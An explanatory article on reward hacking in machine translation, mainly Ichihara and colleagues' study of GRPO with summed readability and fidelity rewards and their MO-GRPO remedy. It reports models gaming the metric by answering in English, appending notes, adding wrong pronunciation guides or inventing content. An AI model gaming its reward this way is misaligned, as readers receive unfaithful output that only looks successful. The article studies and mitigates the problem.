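# Reward hacking in machine translation trained on readability and fidelity scores

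## What does it mean to train a translation model against a score?

Reward hacking in machine translation occurs when a model trained to raise an automatic score, such as one for readability, does so in an unintended way that makes its translations worse. It may leave out part of the text, add things that the original does not contain, or stop writing in the requested language. The same kind of failure occurs throughout reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different behaviours and those that score higher become more frequent.

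Translation models traditionally learn by imitation. *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which developers collect sentences paired with translations (parallel text) and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each next word of the paired translation. A model trained against a score doesn't have to reproduce one particular translation. It writes its own, and a metric rates the result.

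### Policy, reward and one update

A translation model writes its output piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the source sentence and whatever it has written so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole translation. For a source sentence x and a translation y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

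π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × π(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

The policy is the model's probability distribution over possible translations of a sentence. Some translations are likely and others very unlikely, and training shifts probability among them. The reward is the number each finished translation receives. It can come from a single metric or from a sum of several, such as one for readability and one for fidelity. Fidelity is how completely and correctly a translation conveys the meaning of its source.

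Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics, is a common way to update a policy using rewards. In each update, the current policy randomly samples a group of different translations of a source sentence, and the reward function scores each one. Suppose four translations score 60, 70, 70 and 80. The average is 70, so the update makes the last translation more likely and the first less likely, and does not favor or penalize the middle two. The size of each adjustment depends on the translation's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores. Training repeats this process thousands of times with other sentences.

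GRPO has no standard of quality outside the group, so the best of several bad translations still counts as a success. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, this is why developers often run GRPO with many samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The translation experiments tend to use fewer. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) and *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) both used eight. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an output also gets the same advantage. If a translation scores well because it omits a difficult clause, the update reinforces the omission along with the good wording.

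The training objective also includes a KL penalty, which subtracts an amount that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Developers choose the penalty's weight, which Ichihara and colleagues set to 0.04 and Liu and colleagues to 0.01. *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that staying close enough to the starting policy can guarantee a real improvement, and that a less reliable reward calls for a stronger penalty. But at any fixed weight, the policy still moves where a change in behaviour raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty, and Ichihara and colleagues saw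 reward hacking with the penalty switched on.

### Three families of score

A reference-based metric compares the model's output with a human translation, called the reference. For the German sentence "Der Zug fährt mittags ab", the reference might be "The train leaves at noon". BLEU, the best-known such metric, counts shared words and shared short sequences of words. The correct output "The train departs at midday" shares only three of its five words with the reference, while the incorrect "The train leaves at night" shares four. Another metric, chrF, counts shared sequences of characters, so the right word with a different ending still gets partial credit. This suits languages in which words take many forms. BLEURT and COMET are learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, so a good paraphrase such as "midday" for "noon" need not lower the score much.

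Quality estimation (QE) scores a translation without a reference. A QE model such as CometKiwi takes the German sentence and the English output and returns a number. MetricX works with or without a reference, and *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) used it as a QE metric by leaving the reference empty. MetricX scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, so developers flip the sign before using them as a reward.

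The remaining family rates how the output reads. Here the source may play no part at all, and the oldest widely used formula shows this plainly. Rudolf Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, explains the Reading Ease score that he developed in the 1940s for English:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

A higher Flesch score means the text is easier to read. Flesch's own example is "John has a profound affection for Mary", which has seven words and eleven syllables. The formula deducts about 7.1 for sentence length and 132.9 for word length, which leaves a score of 67, within his range for plain English. Flesch gives "John loves Mary" a score of 92, though calculating it by hand gives 91.

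If these sentences were translations, "John hates Mary" would score the same as "John loves Mary", whatever the original said, because their counts are the same. Flesch also gives a long sentence, with a score of 32, that contrasts John's affection for Mary with his cooler feelings for Lucy, Fran and Sue. Translating all of that as "John loves Mary" would raise the score by 60 points but omit the other three people. Other English formulas can't detect these errors either. The five that *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* applied to journal abstracts take a single text as input and use its counts of words, sentences and syllables, and in one case a list of 3,000 familiar words.

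Japanese has its own readability formula, jReadability, which its makers designed for foreigners learning the language. PyPI's *jReadability* page gives the score as 11.724 minus five deductions: one for the average number of words per sentence, and one each for the percentages of Chinese-origin words, native Japanese words, verbs and particles (short words that mark grammatical roles). A text with none of those four kinds of word would lose points only for the length of its sentences.

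Some readability scores come from trained models rather than word counts. To measure naturalness, meaning how much a translation resembles text written by people in the target language, the Google team prompted a language model to mark passages that did not sound like a native speaker's, unless the awkwardness came from the source. Developers also combine readability and fidelity scores. Google's reward combined chrF, two QE metrics, the naturalness rater and a general-purpose reward model. According to *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent trained its translation model with GRPO on a language model's combined score for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural fit.

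### Why developers use automatic rewards

Human judgement would be a better reward than a metric, and Ramos and colleagues call it the most reliable way to assess a translation system. But training requires more ratings than professional translators can produce in the time available, and a metric can produce them fast enough. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) ran at least ten rounds of training. Each round drew 1,024 source sentences and sampled eight translations of each, which made 8,192 translations to rate before the model could be updated.

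Reference translations are also scarce. Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation among about a hundred languages, many of which have little good parallel text. A QE reward needs only sentences in the source language, which are far easier to find. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained two sizes of an existing translation model with GRPO on source text alone, then checked the results against human references not used in training. Scores on chrF++, a variant of chrF, rose for all 13 languages, by as much as 5.03 points for Traditional Chinese. But the larger model's COMET score for Yoruba fell slightly, and the researchers suspected reward hacking.

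Professional translators found that Google's largest TranslateGemma model made fewer or milder errors than the Gemma 3 model it started from in seven of ten language pairs. It was about level in two and worse in one. Google had also trained the model on parallel text before the reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards. It does show that a model can improve after this kind of training in most of the language pairs tested.

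Ichihara and colleagues name the readers who depend on readable translations: children, non-native speakers, and people who need vital information in an emergency such as a natural disaster. A correct evacuation notice is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. A developer with those readers in mind has good reason to put a readability score into the reward. There is equally good reason to add a fidelity score, since the readability formula alone would score the mistranslation "John hates Mary" as highly as the correct translation.

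### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which is what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is what the training computes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur, even though it ignores the kitchen. An incomplete reward is therefore not always dangerous, but it becomes so when the things it omits can together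 outweigh something it includes.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They prove that once every policy with random choices is allowed, a proxy is safe only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant. No translation metric comes close to matching the true ranking exactly, so this definition can't be used to distinguish a training run that went wrong from one that went well.

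Laidlaw and colleagues offer a more usable definition. In their account, a proxy is reasonable only if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. For translation, this means that a metric can be quite good at ranking the starting model's outputs and still fail on the unusual outputs that training makes more common.

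Nobody can compute the true quality of a translation, so researchers use a second metric or human raters in its place. He et al. trained on a QE metric and used BLEURT as the check. In three of four settings, the reward kept rising after BLEURT began to fall. They trained the model to imitate the best-scoring of eight translations rather than using GRPO, so the problem does not depend on one algorithm.

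For a translation model, reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. An ordinary translation error does not raise the reward. TranslateGemma did worse than its starting model in only one language pair, Japanese to English, because it mistranslated names. Nothing in Google's report suggests that wrong names earned a higher reward, so the evidence so far points to ordinary error.

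In one example from He and colleagues, the source was a Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. The QE metric gave the correct English translation 2.84 points and gave 5.60 to a version that added five invented rules, including never to drink alone. Translation models occasionally make mistakes like this without reinforcement learning, but the mistakes become more common once the reward favours them. He and colleagues found that outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language were rare through the early and middle stages of training but could surge late in training.

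Deliberate simplification is harder to separate from reward hacking, since it also removes things to make a text easier. Flesch told writers to keep shortening their words and sentences until they reached the score they wanted, which is optimising against a metric by hand. The advice is sound because a human writer is also trying to get the message across. "John loves Mary" loses a shade of "profound affection", but a reader who asked for plain English would probably accept that. An evacuation notice can likewise lose its polite opening and still be a good translation for a frightened reader with little Japanese. If it loses the time of the evacuation, the readability score may rise by just as much, but the translation has failed. The difference is whether the easier text still serves its purpose for the person who asked for it, which a readability formula does not measure.

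Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with separate rewards for readability and fidelity, but the model learned to answer in English.

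## What happened when models were trained for readability and fidelity together?

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models on the task: that Llama model from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, and Sarashina from the Japanese company SB Intuitions. Only Sarashina specialises in Japanese. All three have about three billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

The training texts came from the 2021 to 2023 rounds of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The researchers tested the models on the 2024 round, whose 997 passages come from news, fiction, speech and social media. The reward was the plain sum of two scores, BLEURT for fidelity and jReadability for readability.

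A third measure compared each model's translations before and after training. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received the English source, a human translation and the two outputs. It picked the better output based on both accuracy and how easily a child or a non-native speaker could read it. The researchers treat the trained model's win rate as their main result because the models were not trained on it. A win rate of 50% means no change.

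They also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Their version subtracts the group's average score from each translation's score but does not divide by the spread, so four translations that score 60, 70, 70 and 80 get advantages of −10, 0, 0 and +10.

### Results in Japanese

| Model | Training | Comparisons won | jReadability | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | none | 50% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 66.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
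| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | none | 50% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 53.0% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 69.6% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Llama | none | 50% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama | GRPO | 35.6% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.77 | 0.63 |

GRPO raised readability and lowered BLEURT in all three models, and their sum, the reward, rose each time. Llama's reward rose the most, from 1.32 to 1.50, but GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained Llama's output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

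Sarashina lost nearly as much BLEURT as Llama but still won 66.0% of comparisons. Qwen won 53.0%, close to no change. If GPT-4o-mini's choices stand in for the true reward, only Llama ended up worse than it started, so only Llama meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Individual outputs from the other two models still show the same kind of exploit.

Sarashina's 66.0% win rate is weaker evidence of success than it appears. Dr. GRPO raised the model's readability by only 0.03, compared with 0.16 for GRPO, yet won slightly more often. GRPO's extra readability gain therefore seems to have made little difference, at least to this judge. The judge's results for Qwen are also hard to explain, because Dr. GRPO won 69.6% of comparisons while leaving both average scores unchanged to two decimal places. The translations may have improved in a way that neither metric measures, or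 GPT-4o-mini's choices may reflect some feature of style that has little to do with quality. Human raters could have settled this, but the study had none.

When the researchers trained Sarashina with GRPO on BLEURT alone, its BLEURT score rose by 0.04 to 0.70, so the score did have room to rise. When the reward also included readability, the score fell 0.04 below its level before training.

The Sarashina result also recurred when training was repeated. In *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks*, Ichihara and Jinnai (2025) trained the same model on the same two rewards three times with different random seeds. GRPO ended at 0.63 on BLEURT and 0.86 on readability, and the runs differed by less than about 0.01.

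The effect was smaller in larger models. Ichihara and colleagues found that GRPO raised the readability of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen from 0.66 to 0.69 with no loss of BLEURT. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama, it raised readability from 0.89 to 0.92 and lowered BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.57. These are only two models, and the Llama had little room to improve on readability, so the results don't show that size protects against the problem.

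### What the models wrote

One test sentence begins "Over the past decade, our lives have changed through technology" and adds that many people now work from home. After GRPO, Llama answered, "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". It simplified the sentence but left it in English, and it omitted the part about working from home.

For comparison, Ichihara and colleagues show a translation from another copy of Llama, which they trained with their own method of normalising each reward separately. The translation isn't very good, because it has a clumsy phrase for working from home and omits the statement that our lives have changed. But it is in Japanese, and a Japanese reader would understand some of it.

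| Output | jReadability | BLEURT | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| Japanese | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.09 |

The Japanese output scores 0.12 higher on BLEURT, but the English output scores 0.59 higher on jReadability. If both had appeared in one group during training, the update would have favoured the English output. The Japanese output would have had the higher combined score only if the English output had scored below 0.10 on BLEURT.

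The other two models mostly kept writing Japanese and mixed other text into it. Given a headline about an exhibition of an artist named Siso, Sarashina produced a Japanese sentence, then a long note in English about whether "Siso" might be a misspelling or a pseudonym and why the translation was suitable for elementary school children. With the note, the output scored 0.77 on readability and 0.61 on BLEURT, a sum of 1.38. A plain Japanese headline from the separately normalised model scored 0.57 and 0.77, a sum of 1.34.

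Qwen left the title of a painting in English and got a perfect readability score of 1.0. This case is milder, since human translators sometimes keep a title in the original language. The Japanese output that the researchers show alongside it also has the artist's name in Latin letters.

The cleanest comparison comes from Ichihara and Jinnai, because two copies of Sarashina translated a headline about adapting the old and accommodating the new into the same Japanese sentence. The copy trained with a method that adjusts the reward weights during training gave only that sentence. The copy trained with GRPO added a pronunciation guide in Latin letters. The guide raised readability from 0.74 to 1.0 and lowered BLEURT from 0.83 to 0.72, so the sum rose from 1.57 to 1.72.

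A pronunciation guide could help a learner, but this one is wrong. The Japanese word for "old" is *furui*, but the guide gives "koroi". For "solve" it gives "kyōsō", which normally means "competition".

### Why jReadability favours text that is not Japanese

Lee and Hasebe, in *Readability measurement of Japanese texts based on levelled corpora*, give the size of each deduction in the jReadability formula:

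Score = 11.724 − 0.056 × (words per sentence) − 0.126 × (% Chinese-origin words) − 0.042 × (% native Japanese words) − 0.145 × (% verbs) − 0.044 × (% auxiliary verbs)

The PyPI page for the software used in the translation study lists particles instead of auxiliary verbs, which makes no difference for a text that contains neither.

The scale has six levels, from 0.5 for the hardest texts to 6.4 for the easiest. Lee and Hasebe score a beginner's text made of sentences such as "I like ramen". It averages 8.56 words per sentence, and 63.64% of its words are native Japanese. The five deductions total about 5.65 points, which leaves a score of 6.08, within the easiest level.

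Even this very simple text loses almost half of the starting 11.724 points, mostly from the percentages of Japanese words. The researchers fitted the formula to Japanese textbooks and transcripts of parliamentary debates. Such texts consist largely of words that lower the score, so the starting number has to be high for the results to fall between 0.5 and 6.4.

Llama's English answer has fourteen words in one sentence. If the software tags none of them as Japanese, four of the five deductions are zero:

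11.724 − 0.056 × 14 = 10.94

This is about 4.5 points above the top of the scale. An English sentence would need more than 95 words before its score fell to 6.4. (The translation study reports readability between 0 and 1 without explaining how it converted the scores, so 10.94 can't be matched exactly to the reported 0.99.)

Lee and Hasebe warn that a score outside the range means the text has characteristics their formula cannot properly handle. A teacher who saw a score of 10.94 would know to ignore it, but GRPO would reinforce the output that received it.

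The formula also suits long texts better than single sentences. Its makers built it from files of around 1,000 characters, and Hasebe and Lee (2015) caution in *Introducing a Readability Evaluation System for Japanese Language Education* that it may misjudge texts that are too short. Many WMT passages are a single sentence or headline.

Ichihara and colleagues describe how Llama first avoided difficult Japanese words, then eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all and wrote in English. The formula's coefficients reward each step of such a shift. Replacing Chinese-origin words, which are often technical or abstract, with native Japanese ones raises the score by 0.84 if the change affects a tenth of the words in a text, and it may well make the text easier to read. Replacing the same words with loanwords from Western languages raises the score by 1.26, because loanwords carry no deduction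 for their origin. English words carry no such deduction either, and the formula does not distinguish between simplifying Japanese and abandoning it.

The notes and pronunciation guides raise the score by lowering the percentages. Adding one foreign word for every Japanese word in the beginner's text, without adding any full stops, halves the percentages of Japanese words, verbs and auxiliary verbs, which adds 2.58 points. It also doubles the length of the sentences, which subtracts 0.48. The score rises from 6.08 to 8.18, although the Japanese is as hard as before and the reader has twice as much text to get through.

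### Results in Chinese

The formula can't be the whole explanation, because a similar failure occurred in Chinese with a readability score that isn't based on counts. The researchers scored the Chinese text with TRank, a neural network that Trokhymovych, Sen and Gerlach built to find articles that are too hard for many readers (*An Open Multilingual System for Scoring Readability of Wikipedia*, 2024).

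TRank learned from pairs of articles on the same subject, one from English Wikipedia and one from Simple English Wikipedia, which uses basic English for children and learners. It assigns each article a score S, and training reduces this loss:

loss = max(0, m − (S of the harder article − S of the easier article))

TRank's training loss is zero once the harder article outscores the easier one by at least the margin m, so a higher score means a harder text. Ichihara and colleagues therefore multiplied the score by −1 before adding it to BLEURT.

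Trokhymovych and colleagues tested TRank in 14 languages, not including Chinese, and it ranked at least 80% of the pairs correctly in each. They describe scores for languages other than English as approximations, and caution that the model might not work on writing unlike an encyclopedia's. Both texts in every training pair were in English, so TRank never learned how a Chinese sentence should score relative to an English sentence with the same meaning. A policy that can switch languages may therefore get a lower score just by switching.

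The researchers trained Qwen and Llama for this task:

| Model | Training | Comparisons won | TRank (lower is easier) | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | 50% | −2.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | GRPO | 53.9% | −3.20 | 0.71 |
| Qwen | Dr. GRPO | 62.4% | −2.98 | 0.73 |
| Llama | none | 50% | −2.44 | 0.69 |
| Llama | GRPO | 33.2% | −2.98 | 0.62 |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 28.3% | −3.15 | 0.60 |

Qwen again improved slightly, and Llama got worse. Dr. GRPO had harmed Llama less than GRPO did in Japanese, but it harmed Llama more in Chinese, so leaving out the division by the spread, as Dr. GRPO does, evidently doesn't protect a model reliably.

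Ichihara and colleagues also used langdetect, an automatic language identifier, to measure how often Llama's output was in the wrong language. The share of output that was not Chinese was 14.7% before training, 68.7% after GRPO and 70.7% after Dr. GRPO. These runs had no penalty for using another language. For Japanese, the researchers give examples of wrong-language output but no percentages.

Langdetect makes mistakes, probably more often on short posts. It recognised only 851 of the test set's 997 human reference translations as Chinese, and the researchers calculated their percentages against those 851. Some of the 14.7% may therefore be Chinese that the tool failed to recognise, but such errors seem unlikely to explain a rise of 54 percentage points.

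### An error that Llama already made

The 14.7% matters because GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. If Llama had never answered a request for Chinese in another language, no group would have contained such an answer, and the higher reward for it would have had no effect.

If each sample during training had a 14.7% chance of being in the wrong language, independently of the others, about 72% of the groups of eight samples per source sentence would contain at least one wrong-language output. Such errors probably cluster on certain sentences, so the true share would be lower.

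GRPO also strongly reinforces a rare high-scoring output. If seven Chinese outputs have the same score and a single English output scores higher, the English one gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The size of the gap doesn't matter, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Wrong-language outputs then become slightly more likely to appear in the next group, and the process repeats.

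This explanation fits the Chinese results at least as well as a gradual shift away from hard words does, and both could have happened in the same run. It may also account for the scores of the eight-billion-parameter Llama in the Japanese experiment. Before any training, that model scored 0.59 on BLEURT and 0.89 on readability, almost exactly what the smaller Llama scored after GRPO. The researchers don't report which language the larger model was writing in, but its scores are what one would expect from a model that often answered in English.

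## Why did the readability score outweigh the fidelity score?

The reward was a plain sum, so a gain of 0.1 in readability counted as much as a gain of 0.1 in BLEURT. But GRPO learns only from differences in reward among the outputs in a group, so a score that hardly varies among them has little effect on the update. Readability varied much more than BLEURT, and Ichihara and colleagues trace the reward hacking to this imbalance.

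On the WMT test set, they measured the spread of each score by its standard deviation, roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. In Japanese, jReadability's standard deviation was 2.2 to 3.4 times BLEURT's, depending on the model and the kind of text. The difference was far larger in Chinese because TRank isn't confined to a range from 0 to 1. For fiction, social media posts and speech, TRank's standard deviation was 11 to 24 times BLEURT's.

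These figures come from translations of different sentences, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same sentence. However, the researchers also tracked both spreads while training Sarashina with GRPO, and jReadability's spread stayed larger throughout.

### How spread turns into influence

When the reward is a sum, GRPO adds the scores first and normalises afterwards. For an output g with rewards R₁, R₂ and so on:

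R(g) = R₁(g) + R₂(g) + …

A(g) = (R(g) − group average of R) ÷ σ

Here A is the advantage and σ is the standard deviation of the summed reward within the group. The first theorem of Ichihara and colleagues gives the correlation between any single reward Rᵢ and the advantage:

correlation(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Cᵢ) ÷ (σᵢ × σ)

σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, and Cᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards. (A covariance is positive if two scores tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.) A correlation near 1 means that the update mostly favours outputs that score well on this reward. A correlation near 0 means that the reward barely matters, and a negative one means that training tends to work against it.

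The proof uses the fact that the advantage is the summed reward, shifted and rescaled. The advantage's covariance with Rᵢ is therefore the covariance of the sum with Rᵢ, divided by σ. The sum contains Rᵢ itself, which contributes σᵢ², and the other rewards, which contribute Cᵢ. Dividing by σᵢ turns the covariance into a correlation. The researchers state the theorem for an infinitely large group, but the same formula applies to a group of eight, with the spreads and covariances of those eight outputs.

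If the rewards are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to σᵢ ÷ σ. For example, if two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The first reward then has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage, and the second has a correlation of 0.98.

The spreads for Llama's translations of social media posts give a rough estimate of how much each score influenced the advantage in the experiment. If the two scores were uncorrelated, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.38 with BLEURT and 0.92 with readability in Japanese, and of 0.09 and more than 0.99 in Chinese.

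Readability and BLEURT were negatively correlated during training, at least in the Japanese runs where the researchers measured this. With two rewards, BLEURT's correlation with the advantage turns negative once the correlation between the two scores falls below −σ(BLEURT) ÷ σ(readability). For the posts, that threshold is −0.41 in Japanese and only −0.09 in Chinese. Below that threshold, GRPO tends to make the more faithful outputs in a group less likely, rather than just neglecting fidelity. This may be why BLEURT ended below its starting level in all five GRPO runs of the main comparison, three in Japanese and two in Chinese.

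The theorem also explains why Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by σ, has had mixed results. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number changes the size of the update but not which reward it follows. The researchers show that the correlations are the same under Dr. GRPO.

Modestly reducing the readability score's weight does little, because when one reward supplies nearly all of the spread, dividing by the spread largely cancels its weight. In the Chinese example, halving TRank's weight would lower its correlation with the advantage only from 0.996 to 0.984. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports an extreme case with language-model agents, which act in a sequence of steps. The agents earned an extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Although this reward was capped, it dominated the advantage through its variance, and training collapsed at every weight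 tried over a tenfold range.

### Normalising each score first

The remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, Multi-Objective GRPO (MO-GRPO), reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

A(g) = (R₁(g) − average of R₁) ÷ σ₁ + (R₂(g) − average of R₂) ÷ σ₂ + …

Every reward now has the same spread when it enters the sum. The second theorem shows that if K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two rewards and 0.58 for three.

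When there are exactly two rewards, they have equal influence even if they are correlated. The general formula for each reward's correlation with the advantage then simplifies to √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. At ρ = −0.5, each reward's correlation with the advantage is 0.5. As ρ approaches −1, both correlations with the advantage approach zero because gains on one score are offset by losses on the other, so the model learns little from either.

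MO-GRPO also gives the same advantages if a reward is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it, so the units of the scores don't matter. In plain GRPO, reporting BLEURT as 57 instead of 0.57 would make fidelity far outweigh readability.

### Four translations, scored both ways

In an invented example, a group contains three Japanese translations, A to C, and an English output, D, which has the same two scores as Llama's English answer about working from home.

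| Output | Readability | BLEURT | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.72 | −1.28 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.69 | −0.56 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| D (English) | 0.99 | 0.57 | 1.34 | −0.02 |

Summing the two scores first gives D the highest total by a clear margin. D scores 0.59 higher than A on readability and only 0.15 lower on BLEURT, so the update pushes the model towards English.

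When each score is normalised first, D gets 1.34 for readability and −1.36 for BLEURT, which nearly cancel. B gets −0.60 and 0.68, and wins narrowly. Normalising removes the incentive to switch language but barely penalises the switch. D still ranks above A, the most faithful translation of the four.

The result is also sensitive to the BLEURT score. If BLEURT had given the English output 0.60, which is the average for Llama after GRPO, D would have won with an advantage of 0.18.

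The example is extreme in that its two scores have a correlation of about −0.999, so any gain in readability lowers fidelity almost in proportion. Ichihara and colleagues found that the correlation stayed far from −1 while they trained with MO-GRPO and weakened over time. Real groups would more often include an output that does well on both scores, and normalising would then favour it more strongly.

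### How well did normalising work?

The researchers first tried the method on a 50-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among 50 options of unknown value. Each of the three rewards was the value of the chosen option plus random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second so that the two would conflict. Over five repetitions, MO-GRPO found better options sooner than GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

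However, the best option was the same for all three rewards, so the bandit tests whether a noisy reward outweighs precise ones. This is a different problem from a conflict between readability and fidelity.

The translation experiments are a better test. This table shows how much each method changed the scores from their levels before training. For Chinese, a lower TRank means better readability.

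| Language and model | Readability gain, GRPO | Readability gain, MO-GRPO | BLEURT change, GRPO | BLEURT change, MO-GRPO | Comparisons won, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.04 | +0.03 | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.23 | 0.02 | −0.05 | +0.01 | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.47 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 68.1% |
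| Chinese, Llama | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.07 | +0.02 | 71.7% |

No model's BLEURT score fell any longer, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's output in every row. Llama changed most in Japanese, where it ended at 0.66 on BLEURT and 0.69 on readability and won 68.8% of comparisons, compared with 35.6% after GRPO. When translating into Chinese, Llama still produced the wrong language in 5.6% of its output, compared with 14.7% before training and 68.7% after GRPO. So in practice the method did more than remove the incentive to switch language, and the four-output example is too pessimistic about typical groups.

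Most of the readability gain from GRPO disappeared under MO-GRPO. Sarashina kept 38% of it, and Llama in Japanese kept only 9%. Some of the lost gain was never real, since it came from English text. But a developer who trained Llama with MO-GRPO to help children and non-native speakers would have raised its readability score only from 0.67 to 0.69, which is hardly a success on the measure that motivated the training.

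Qwen's result in Japanese is the hardest to interpret. Its new translations won 88.8% of comparisons, the highest rate in the study, although their BLEURT score was unchanged and their readability score rose by only 0.01. The two scores don't explain why GPT-4o-mini preferred these translations, which makes the other win rates weaker evidence that balancing the scores improved translation.

Group size also affected the balance between readability and fidelity under GRPO. With two samples per source sentence, Sarashina trained with GRPO scored 0.67 on BLEURT and 0.77 on readability. With six, it scored 0.64 on BLEURT and 0.87 on readability. With MO-GRPO, it scored 0.68 or 0.69 on BLEURT and 0.75 or 0.76 on readability at every group size. MO-GRPO's cautious updates are easiest to see in a group of two, where normalising gives the better output on each score a positive value and the other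 an equal negative one. If each output is better on one score, the values cancel and the model learns nothing from that group. It learns only when the same output is better on both scores, or when one of the scores is tied.

The results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama are less reassuring. MO-GRPO raised its BLEURT from 0.59 to 0.62 but left its readability at 0.89, far above what the smaller models scored when they wrote Japanese. If the larger model often answered in English before training, as its scores suggest, it probably still did afterwards.

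Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to follow general instructions, with one reward that tends to favour long answers and another that favours answers close in length to a reference answer. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first reward from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.37. With MO-GRPO, the scores were 5.28 and 0.42. The researchers regard staying close to the starting model as the right outcome when two rewards conflict, though a developer could get nearly the same scores without this training.

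### GDPO and CorrGRPO

In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed nearly the same method as MO-GRPO for a different reason. They also normalise each reward within the group, but then normalise the summed advantages across the whole training batch. The second normalisation stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards.

The GDPO paper argues that GRPO loses information when it combines rewards. If a group has two outputs scored on two pass-or-fail tests, and the first output fails both, GRPO gives the second output the same advantage whether it passes one test or both, because it divides by the spread of the summed rewards. GDPO gives the second output twice as much advantage for passing both tests as for passing one.

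Translation scores are continuous, so exact ties are rare, but the same loss can occur. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that when GRPO sums continuous rewards before normalising, it treats outputs with the same sum identically, however different their individual scores are. Their task, describing images, is close to translation, and their three rewards measure whether a caption's statements are correct, whether it covers what a reference caption mentions, and whether it reads well. They report that GDPO's normalisation worked better than plain GRPO on this task, so the approach isn't limited to pass-or-fail rewards.

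Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. When they trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, accuracy averaged 32.8% over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of outputs in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When their only change to GRPO was to remove its division by the spread, as Dr. GRPO does, none of the outputs had the correct format.

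The mathematics experiments are more relevant to readability, because one reward was much easier to earn than the other. Models could earn one point for a correct answer and one for keeping the response under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with either GRPO or GDPO reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped at first. The model favored the easier reward even when both rewards had equal influence.

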